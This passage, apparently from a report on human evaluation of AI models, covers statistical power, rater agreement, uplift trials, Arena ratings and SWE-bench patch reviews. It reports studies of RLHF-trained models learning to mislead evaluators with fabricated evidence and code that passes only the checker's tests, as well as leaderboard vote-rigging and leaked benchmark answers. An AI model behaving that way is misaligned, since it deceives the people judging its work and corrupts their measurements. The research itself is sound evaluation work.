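A result of "no significant difference" needs similar caution. If R wins 51 of 100 independent comparisons, the interval runs from 41% to 61%, so R may be much worse or much better. With 783 comparisons, the same win rate would give an interval of 47.5% to 54.5%, which rules out the improvement the company wanted. Small margins are common enough for this to matter. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive Arena votes and found six in which the winner's share of votes was within ten points of 50%. The typical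 pair among those six needed about 506 votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter limit of 0.5% on false alarms for new claims that AI causes an effect, because early studies in a young field set precedents. This would raise the company's requirement from 783 independent comparisons to about 1,330, or 1,930 if each rater makes 10. The stricter limit seems sensible for a surprising claim of benefit. But in a test for harm with the same number of participants, it makes a real danger easier to miss, so a safety team might reasonably choose a looser limit.

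### Agreement between raters

Raters can agree often by chance, especially when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two pharmacists each judge the same 100 answers.

| | Second pharmacist: harmful | Second pharmacist: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
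| First pharmacist: harmful | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First pharmacist: harmless | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The two pharmacists agree on 90 of the 100 answers, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. The first calls 10% of answers harmful and the second 12%, so by chance they would both say "harmful" 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2% of the time and both say "harmless" 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 80.4%, and κ = (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49. Of the 16 answers that at least one pharmacist calls harmful, they agree on only six.

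A low kappa doesn't show why raters disagree. Some disagreement is noise, as when a rater is tired, misreads the question, or has no preference and guesses. Researchers can measure this noise by showing each rater a few pairs twice, some time apart, with the sides swapped. If raters often reverse their choices, the study needs clearer instructions, more careful raters, or more judgments to average.

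Other disagreement reflects real differences between people. Suppose half the raters always prefer R's full explanations and half always prefer D's short ones. Two raters chosen at random would agree about half the time, kappa would be near 0, and the win rate would be 50%, even though every rater was perfectly consistent. Training them to agree would hide the most useful finding, that the company has two kinds of user and might offer a setting for length. To find such patterns, researchers should name the groups in advance and recruit enough people in each. Testing whether an effect differs between groups takes roughly four times the sample needed for the overall effect.

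How a team should handle disagreement between raters also depends on whether the question has a correct answer. People can reasonably differ over which of two friendly letters they prefer, but whether two medicines interact is usually a matter of fact. If pharmacists disagree about an interaction, at least one of them is probably mistaken, and the team should have them check the evidence instead of treating the split as a difference in taste.

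### What trials with users add

To test whether the assistants help people, as well as which one people prefer, the company could give people a task, such as working out whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and randomly assign them to use R, D or no assistant.

The choice of comparison group determines what the trial can show. Comparing R with D shows which model is better, but not whether either is better than a search engine. If the comparison group gets nothing, almost any source of information will look useful. The groups' web pages should also look the same apart from the assistant, or the trial may measure the benefit of a nicer page.

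Participants in the comparison group may use AI anyway. Suppose using the assistant raises success by 20 percentage points, everyone offered it uses it, and a quarter of the comparison group secretly use something equally good. The groups will differ by only 15 points. The main analysis should still compare everyone by assigned group, because excluding people who broke the rules would undo the random assignment. A second analysis can divide the 15 points by 0.75, the difference between the groups in the proportion using AI. This recovers the 20-point effect if the assignment affected success only through AI use.

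McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, interviewed people who had run such trials on chemical and biological tasks. One difficulty was that search engines now contain AI, so even a comparison group limited to the internet can still use it. Some studies restrict this group to the kind of online resources available in 2023. This gives a cleaner estimate of what AI adds, but doesn't show what people would do today without the new model. The company is choosing a product for today's users, so it should probably allow ordinary search and record what people use.

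Payment affects how hard participants work. People trying to recover their own deposit will work harder than participants paid by the hour. A bonus for correct answers can narrow that gap, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat, so the researchers need a way to monitor which tools people use.

Dropout can make an assistant appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose 50 of 100 people in each group would succeed, with or without the assistant. If 20 of those who would have failed in the comparison group get frustrated and leave, 50 of the remaining 80 succeed, or 62.5%. The assistant now appears to lower success by 12.5 points. People may also refuse to join, as some software developers did when a productivity trial might have required them to work without AI. Researchers should report who left each group and try to collect results from them.

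Several practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that results depended heavily on participants' skill with AI, and that people often used the tools less than researchers expected. Training everyone beforehand reduces this variation, but it also changes what the study measures. A misuse study may need trained participants because it measures what a determined person could achieve. The advice company wants to know what ordinary users achieve, so it should give participants no more help than its product does. If a study does provide training, both groups should get it, because the training may also teach participants about the task.

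Finally, the model may be out of date before the results appear. The researchers can at least use the same exact version throughout the trial, so that an update doesn't give early and late participants different treatments. They can also keep the tasks, marking scheme and web pages so they can repeat the trial with the next model, since the original results may not apply to it.

All this makes trials expensive. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate is available. Detecting an effect of 0.3 with the document's 0.5% limit on false alarms and 80% power requires about 296 people per group, or nearly 900 for the company's three groups. The guidance's 33 recommendations include blinded marking, checking agreement between markers, and measuring people's experience with AI before assigning them to groups. Nobody has yet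 tested whether following them produces better studies, as the document acknowledges.

### Reporting and reproducibility

Readers can judge a human evaluation only if its report gives enough detail. STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities in developers' model reports. A report earns one point for each of the 28 criteria it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The scored criteria do not cover human uplift studies, though the interviews above were a first step towards covering them. Many of the criteria would still suit the advice company's report, such as stating the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test, who the graders were, and how well they agreed. A particularly useful criterion is stating which results would have changed the conclusion. STREAM assesses how openly a developer reports a test, so a badly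 designed study could still score full marks.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) introduces a form for recording the details of evaluations in natural language processing. A completed datasheet can reveal a weakness that readers would otherwise miss. The datasheet for *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a method for checking whether a rewritten legal sentence keeps its meaning, records that the study had five expert evaluators and a statistical power of 0.33 for comparing the two best automatic measures. If the difference between those measures was real and of the expected size, the study had about a two in three chance of missing it.

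Such forms address poor reporting in past human evaluations. In the ReproHum project, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, set out to repeat human evaluations from leading NLP publications. They found 177 candidate papers from 2018 to 2022 and set aside 61, including any that needed highly specialised participants or would cost more than about $2,000 in participant payments. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 had enough publicly available information to repeat the study. For 59 of them, even the number of participants was unclear.

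The team wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers, and 39% replied. Many no longer had the files, often because they had left the university where they did the work as students. After several rounds of questions, the team had full details of 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the total. It chose six to repeat and found errors or design flaws in five. These papers mostly predate today's chat assistants, and reporting may have improved since. But researchers can lose or omit such details whatever technology they test, and a company's internal study may leave even less of a record.

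Partner laboratories eventually repeated a number of evaluations, after the project team obtained detailed information from the original researchers. The 2025 collection reports how far the original and repeat scores spread around their average, as a percentage adjusted for the small number of studies. Belz and colleagues call a spread of up to about 10% good, about 10% to 30% medium, and anything higher poor. By those rough limits, 8 of the 26 evaluations had good reproducibility, 13 medium and 5 poor. Results across the whole field would probably be worse, since the sample includes only studies whose authors supplied the details.

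In one evaluation that reproduced poorly, two evaluators checked computer-written definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. Both found errors in 16% of one system's definitions in the original study and in 57% in the repeat. In a study of whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning, the system that ranked first in the original came last in the repeat. Another study asked people which of two sentences was closer in meaning to a third. When it was repeated with two new groups of 120 people, both groups ranked the four paraphrasing systems in the original order.

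Evaluations with at least seven raters generally gave more consistent results when repeated, with a spread below 23 in 13 of 14 cases. Larger samples should give more stable averages, although studies with many raters may also have had simpler tasks. The ranking of systems sometimes stayed the same even when their scores changed. When one laboratory repeated a test of questions written for children's stories, its raters gave every system a lower score but ranked them in the same order. The advice company can therefore put more trust in a finding that R beats D than in R's average rating.

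Some failures happen because researchers make mistakes when they copy files and combine results by hand. Thomson and Belz (2024) argue in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems* that software should run as much of the experiment as practical. This would also make the experiment easier for others to repeat.

### Rich description or statistical power

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that statistical power is the wrong goal for uplift studies. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Each tried to insert a gene into harmless bacteria, get the bacteria to produce a protein and prepare a sample for testing. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

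On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all the steps, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had completed them. Tests then confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the o1 group and two in the other group.

The researchers also observed problems that these totals don't include. In earlier sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. Even o1's replies were often so detailed that reading them slowed the work down.

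Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from this experience that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and outcomes are too hard to measure. They would record the number and type of mistakes at each stage and give observers' notes as much weight as the success rates. They think regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies.

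They are right to value description, because a success rate would never have revealed the imaginary red button. That finding suggests both a way to improve the assistant and a possible safeguard against misuse. Dividing the task into stages is also a good idea, because it shows where people fail.

Differences between people are a reason to recruit more participants. In a study that compared an o1 group with an internet group, each group had only five people, so one unusually capable volunteer could change a success rate by 20 points. The o1 group's success rate on the first attempt was 40 points higher, but the 95% interval runs from about 16 points in favour of the internet group to 73 in favour of the o1 group. The study can't establish whether o1 helped, and its authors acknowledge that it lacked the power for a statistically significant result.

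Adequate power is sometimes achievable. If o1 really raised success from 20% to 60%, a study would need about 23 people per group for 80% power, by the usual approximation. For a rise from 60% to 80%, the difference after two attempts, it would need about 82 per group. Laboratory studies of that size are expensive, but a group of institutions could afford them, and Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest large studies run by a consortium.

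As a rule of thumb, they propose a treatment group about as large as 1 divided by the chance that a would-be attacker gives up after a failure. For a very determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people, so that the study can detect success that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such success, and a 95% chance would require about 300 people.

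How much statistical power a study needs depends on how the result will be used. Ten people are enough to discover that an interface confuses beginners. But developers also cite tests of dangerous capabilities to support claims about a model's level of risk, and a small study of this kind is most misleading when it finds no effect. If three people in each group had succeeded, a developer might have reported that the model gave no uplift, although the data would have been compatible with a large one.

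## Preference votes and ratings

Public voting sites collect millions of judgments about language models, while laboratory studies often struggle to recruit enough people. The best-known site is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, and developers advertise their models' rankings on it. The large number of votes makes chance a smaller problem than in most human evaluations. It is harder to know whether the voters resemble other users and whether the answers they prefer are correct.

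### From votes to ratings

Win rates alone can't rank models fairly, because a model could win often by meeting weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, takes the strength of opponents into account. It gives each language model a rating, R, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two ratings. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the formula is

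P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is rated 1,100 and B is rated 1,000, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A's expected win rate is 1/1.56, or 64%.

| A's lead in points | A's expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 35 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The reward model behind InstructGPT used the same equation in different units. A gap of 1 in its scores corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

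With only two models, the rating gap follows directly from the votes. If A wins 64 of 100, its lead is 400 × log10(64/36), or 100 points. With hundreds of models, a computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. The ratings can then predict results between models that voters never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time.

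That forecast assumes that a single scale can describe people's preferences. If most voters preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because each pair differed in a different way, no three ratings could fit the results.

### Chatbot Arena

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation or vote for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. To learn more from each vote, the site pairs models of similar strength more often, and the rating calculation corrects for this uneven sampling.

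By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. The conversations averaged 1.3 turns, and 77% were in English. Chiang and colleagues found that the prompts were varied and that the votes agreed well with those of expert raters. They also devised a cautious ranking method, in which a model's rank is 1 plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place.

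The university project has since become a company, which renamed itself Arena on 28 January 2026. At the time, it had more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. Arena's *FAQ* lists separate leaderboards for text, search, web development, images, video and agents, among others. Only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the rankings. The calculation now also adjusts for the style of an answer, which should reduce the advantage of answers that merely look thorough. Arena supports itself by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, so it can earn money from companies whose models it ranks.

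### Private testing and unequal access

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena. They found that Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. A developer could keep those scores private and release only the version that voters liked best.

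To see how much difference this could make, the researchers entered one model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models between them. A 17-point gap implies a win rate of 52.4%, and the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, so chance easily explains the gap. But a developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

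Developers also received very different amounts of data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models received 29.7%. This data is valuable because it shows what Arena's visitors ask and like. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts scored by an AI judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

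Arena disputed much of this in a reply. It said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January, and that ArenaHard's results don't apply to Arena itself. It also denied having a secret policy, and LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had published rules for testing unreleased models anonymously. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions of a model, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear on this point.

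The two sides also disagree about how much private testing inflates a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but reported it inconsistently, giving about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The simulated gain also depends on how much they assumed the versions differ. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes arrive.

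Luck alone would produce a gain of roughly that size. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. Collecting new votes corrects for luck, but a version that suits Arena's voters especially well will keep its advantage. Arena considers this good because it helps developers find their best model, but that is true only if Arena's voters want what other users want.

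The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Arena was customised to appeal to human voters, according to a statement from Arena that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and added the publicly available version to the site.

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several versions of a model privately. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly dropped 205 and officially listed only 47. They had asked for further changes, including a limit on private versions and the publication of every score. Willison pointed out that the hidden scores would be useful to outsiders because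 they would show how well a company's models do in general.

### Bad votes and close races

Visitors to Arena have little reason to vote carefully, and developers could benefit from rigging votes on their own models. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) measured how much each problem could change the rankings by altering a public collection of Arena votes. Replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved one of the three tracked models up five places and another down five, and left the third where it was. Giving a dishonest developer control of 10% of the votes on its own model raised Llama 2 7B Chat from 21st to 17th and Mistral 7B Instruct from 36th to 29th.

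To cheat, a developer has to recognise its model's answers while the names are hidden. It can do this by calculating how likely its model was to write each word. The researchers' version of this test recognised at least 91% of the three models' answers and wrongly identified 10% to 13% of other models' answers as coming from those three. In October 2024 the researchers also sent Arena 100 automated queries and got past its bot checks. They voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking.

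Nobody knows how many real votes are careless, and such votes are hard to identify because a conscientious voter may also disagree with others often. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear criteria and unlimited time, but their agreement was low, with kappa values between −0.12 and 0.27.

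Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the smallest change to the same collection of 57,477 votes that would alter the ranking. Reversing three well-chosen votes or deleting five was enough to replace the top model.

A few votes will always decide which of two nearly tied models is ahead, so this sensitivity is less alarming than it sounds. Across several datasets, putting the lower model clearly ahead, with no overlap between the confidence intervals, took on average 13 times as many changes as just putting it ahead. Changing the same number of votes at random hardly affected the ranking. A buyer can reasonably treat models with overlapping intervals as tied and choose between them on price or their own test.

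### Voters' rising standards

People's votes on the same models can change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

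The researchers tested several other explanations for the rise. It was smaller but still clear on easy English prompts, at 1.30 points a month, and it continued during periods when the site's design didn't change. The same voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month, so new voters don't fully account for the rise. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote.

The most likely explanation is that people got used to better models. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%. The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the change itself. The vote records don't include the prompts, so people may have asked harder questions in ways the difficulty labels missed. The data also can't show whether voters expected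 more or noticed more mistakes.

Choices between models were more stable. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner fell in 2023, when there were few votes, but showed no trend in 2024. This is a good reason to use comparisons. A company that asks users whether an answer is acceptable may see approval fall and wrongly conclude that its model has got worse. It can check by collecting ratings of an old, unchanged model at the same time. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly shift in other unchanged models' results, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

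Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" as half a win for each model, which can slightly shift even Bradley–Terry ratings. Suppose the stronger of two models always wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If 70% of votes pick a winner, it scores 61.7% and leads by 83 rating points. If only 56% do, it scores 59.3% and leads by 66 points, although voters' preference between the two models hasn't changed.

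### Differences between groups of voters

Arena's voters chose to visit a site for comparing AI models. To get a more representative sample, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) created a test called HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, using 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters.

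Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, from the 28 in the study. Participants had to complete at least three turns before judging, and the median conversation had six. Using the same messages makes the conversations easy to compare, but participants had to write follow-ups that suited two different replies, which isn't how people normally use an assistant.

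Participants then chose the better model, or a tie, on five questions:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety
- which model was better overall

Only 10% of the overall judgments were ties, compared with 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, but open-ended preference votes are also a weak test of safety because few everyday requests are risky.

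Petrova and colleagues weighted the results to match census figures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, all now old. Age affected preferences most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

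Some of this movement is due to chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But chance should affect the three kinds of group about equally, so the larger figure for age probably reflects a real difference.

An overall win rate can hide even larger disagreements. Suppose the advice company's new model, R, wins 70% of comparisons among younger users and 40% among older ones. If the groups are the same size, R's overall win rate is (70% + 40%) / 2 = 55%, which is the company's threshold for switching. On the Elo scale, R leads by 147 points among younger users and trails by 70 among older ones. If the company switches, the older half of its users will get a model they like less.

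The sizes of the groups matter as well. If only a fifth of the company's real users are in the younger group, R's expected win rate is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%, and the company should keep D. The company could discover this by weighting the votes by age, but only if it recorded participants' ages and knows its users' ages.

### What approval measures

Even a perfectly representative vote only shows which answers people like. In other experiments, people have liked answers that flattered them and preferred plans that weren't the most helpful.

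Human feedback also under-represents factual errors, and an assertive tone biases it, according to Petrova and colleagues' summary of *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024). A model that confidently gives the wrong dose of a medicine might therefore get higher ratings than one that gives the right dose with a note of caution.

The problem may get worse when developers train models on approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks that had known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct,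 and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more when they judged correctly.

The researchers compared models before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. They trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments to build a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest official tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

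| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points.

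After RLHF, the models' mistakes were harder to spot. The question-answering model's fabricated evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programming model's code was harder to read but often passed the evaluators' own tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. Before RLHF, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its programs typically failed an evaluator's first test.

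Wen and colleagues trained the models again with a correct reward to test whether reinforcement learning itself caused the harm. The question-answering model was rewarded only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing all the official tests. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the harm came from rewarding outputs for looking correct. The control is less convincing for question answering, because the correct reward didn't depend on the quality of the model's arguments. These were often weak, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

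The exact figures are now mainly of historical interest. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and mistakes were easy to miss in the question-answering task. Evaluators had three minutes, but most people would need about 15 to read 5,000 tokens. Even before RLHF, evaluators misjudged more than 40% of the answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The programming experiment also used no human feedback in training, although its two simple tests correlated with evaluators' judgments (0.59) almost as well as those judgments correlated with one another (0.63).

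In the later experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Arena data greatly improved a model's results on Arena-style prompts but helped little elsewhere. This fits the broader concern, but an AI judge scored the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the model misled people.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a reward much like the correct one in Wen and colleagues' control. But programs can't check most everyday advice, so developers still depend on judges who can recognise mistakes. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether people with more expertise or more time would have caught the errors.

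## Experts judging finished work

Arena voters say which of two answers is better, usually without having to use either. In other studies, professionals review a complete piece of work of the kind they do themselves and say whether they would accept it. Two answers may both meet that standard, or neither may. These judgments take longer and the judges are harder to find, so these studies collect hundreds of decisions, while Arena collects millions of votes.

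### Code review by maintainers

The best-studied case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug report or feature request that has since been resolved. An AI agent gets the request and the old code, and writes a set of changes called a patch. Automatic tests then check whether the patch solves the problem without breaking anything else. A score of 60% does not necessarily mean that an agent could handle 60% of the requests such projects receive.

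In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked this interpretation with four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code. Two worked on the machine learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's problems. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

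The review was lenient in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, though a project would normally want tests with a patch. It was also slightly artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks on the old code. METR instead told them that the patches had passed a set of tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had really adopted. They accepted only 68% of them, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is unusable. METR allowed for this by measuring the models against the human patches:

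adjusted acceptance = acceptance rate / 0.68

Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of problems and maintainers accept its patches on 34%. Its adjusted acceptance rate is 34% / 0.68 = 50%, which reduces the gap from its test score from 26 percentage points to 10.

On average, the five models in the study passed the tests on about 56% of the problems. Maintainers accepted their patches on about 21%, a gap of 34.9 percentage points. After the adjustment, the acceptance rate was a little over 30% and the gap was 24.2 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

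The adjusted gap is less certain than METR's margin of error implies, because METR calculated the margin as if the 68% were exact. With only 47 human patches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The gap would then be between about 17 and 30 points, so a gap remains across that range. METR also points out that maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. If they did, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

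Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. Other patches had more serious faults. They broke something else or didn't solve the problem, despite passing the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without working properly. Claude Opus 4 had fewer outright failures and more patches whose only fault was poor quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

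Strictness about final details explains little of the gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' judgments. METR also had the maintainers rate how close each patch was to one they would accept, and about 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

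METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets feedback and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The study is therefore good evidence that a submission can pass the tests without being ready to use, but it gives little indication of how much more work such submissions needed.

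The models are also old, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, and there appears to be no published repeat with 2026 models. It is also unclear from the data how the gap was changing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

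### Tests that reject good work

Automatic tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500. Less than two years later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

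The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the request never mentioned. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working patch that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, the people who fixed one bug in a mathematics library had fixed two others at the same time, and the tests covered all three, but the model's task description covered only one.

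Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A flawless programmer who had never seen the tests could fail all 82 and score 84%. The best models had already scored 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

However, some models had seen the answers. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the request for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the request didn't mention, and the later software version that introduced it. Unfair tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but there's no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out, so a model that has seen more of the answers can outscore a model that is better at programming.

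METR found much less evidence that tests unfairly reject patches. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are likely to be more common among those. A patch that fails an unfair test can also be bad for some other reason. With only 27 problems, the true rate could be nearly one in five.

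OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing it. A review by AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Some tests were so lax that incomplete patches could pass. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By either estimate, at most 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so at least 7.7 points of that top score must come from passing broken tasks.

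In these audits, experienced engineers examined the tests rather than the models' work, as they had in METR's study. This may be a more efficient use of their scarce time, since one corrected test can be used to grade any number of models. But passing a corrected test still doesn't show whether anyone would want to maintain the code.

### GDPval and comparison with professionals

Most jobs produce work that no program can test. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, using realistic tasks written by people who work in them. Professionals compare a model's finished work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The experts wrote the tasks privately, which reduces the risk that the answers were in a model's training data. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that hundreds of experts worked on the benchmark and that it probably cost millions of dollars.

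Models beat GDPval's human baseline soon after its release, but the jobs themselves remained. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sees this as a reason to doubt that the benchmark gives an early sign of automation. The jobs may have remained because employers are slow to change, but the comparison also measures less than it seems to.

Suppose reviewers prefer the model's work in 45% of pairs and the professional's in 40%, and call the rest ties. The model has then matched or beaten the professional 60% of the time, but in 40% of cases the client would have been better off with the professional. The figures don't show whether the model's work in those cases was slightly less polished or contained a mistake that could lose a lawsuit. An employer deciding whether to hand over a task needs to know how often the work is unacceptable and how bad the worst cases are. METR's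 question, whether a maintainer would accept the patch, comes closer to measuring this.

The choice of occupations also affects the result. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, who run a competing benchmark called GDPx, object to choosing fields by their share of the economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), they argue for concentrating on fields where the best models will matter most, such as chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall on their 206 tasks in November 2026, but they call it bad at software engineering, which would tell a software company more than the overall ranking.

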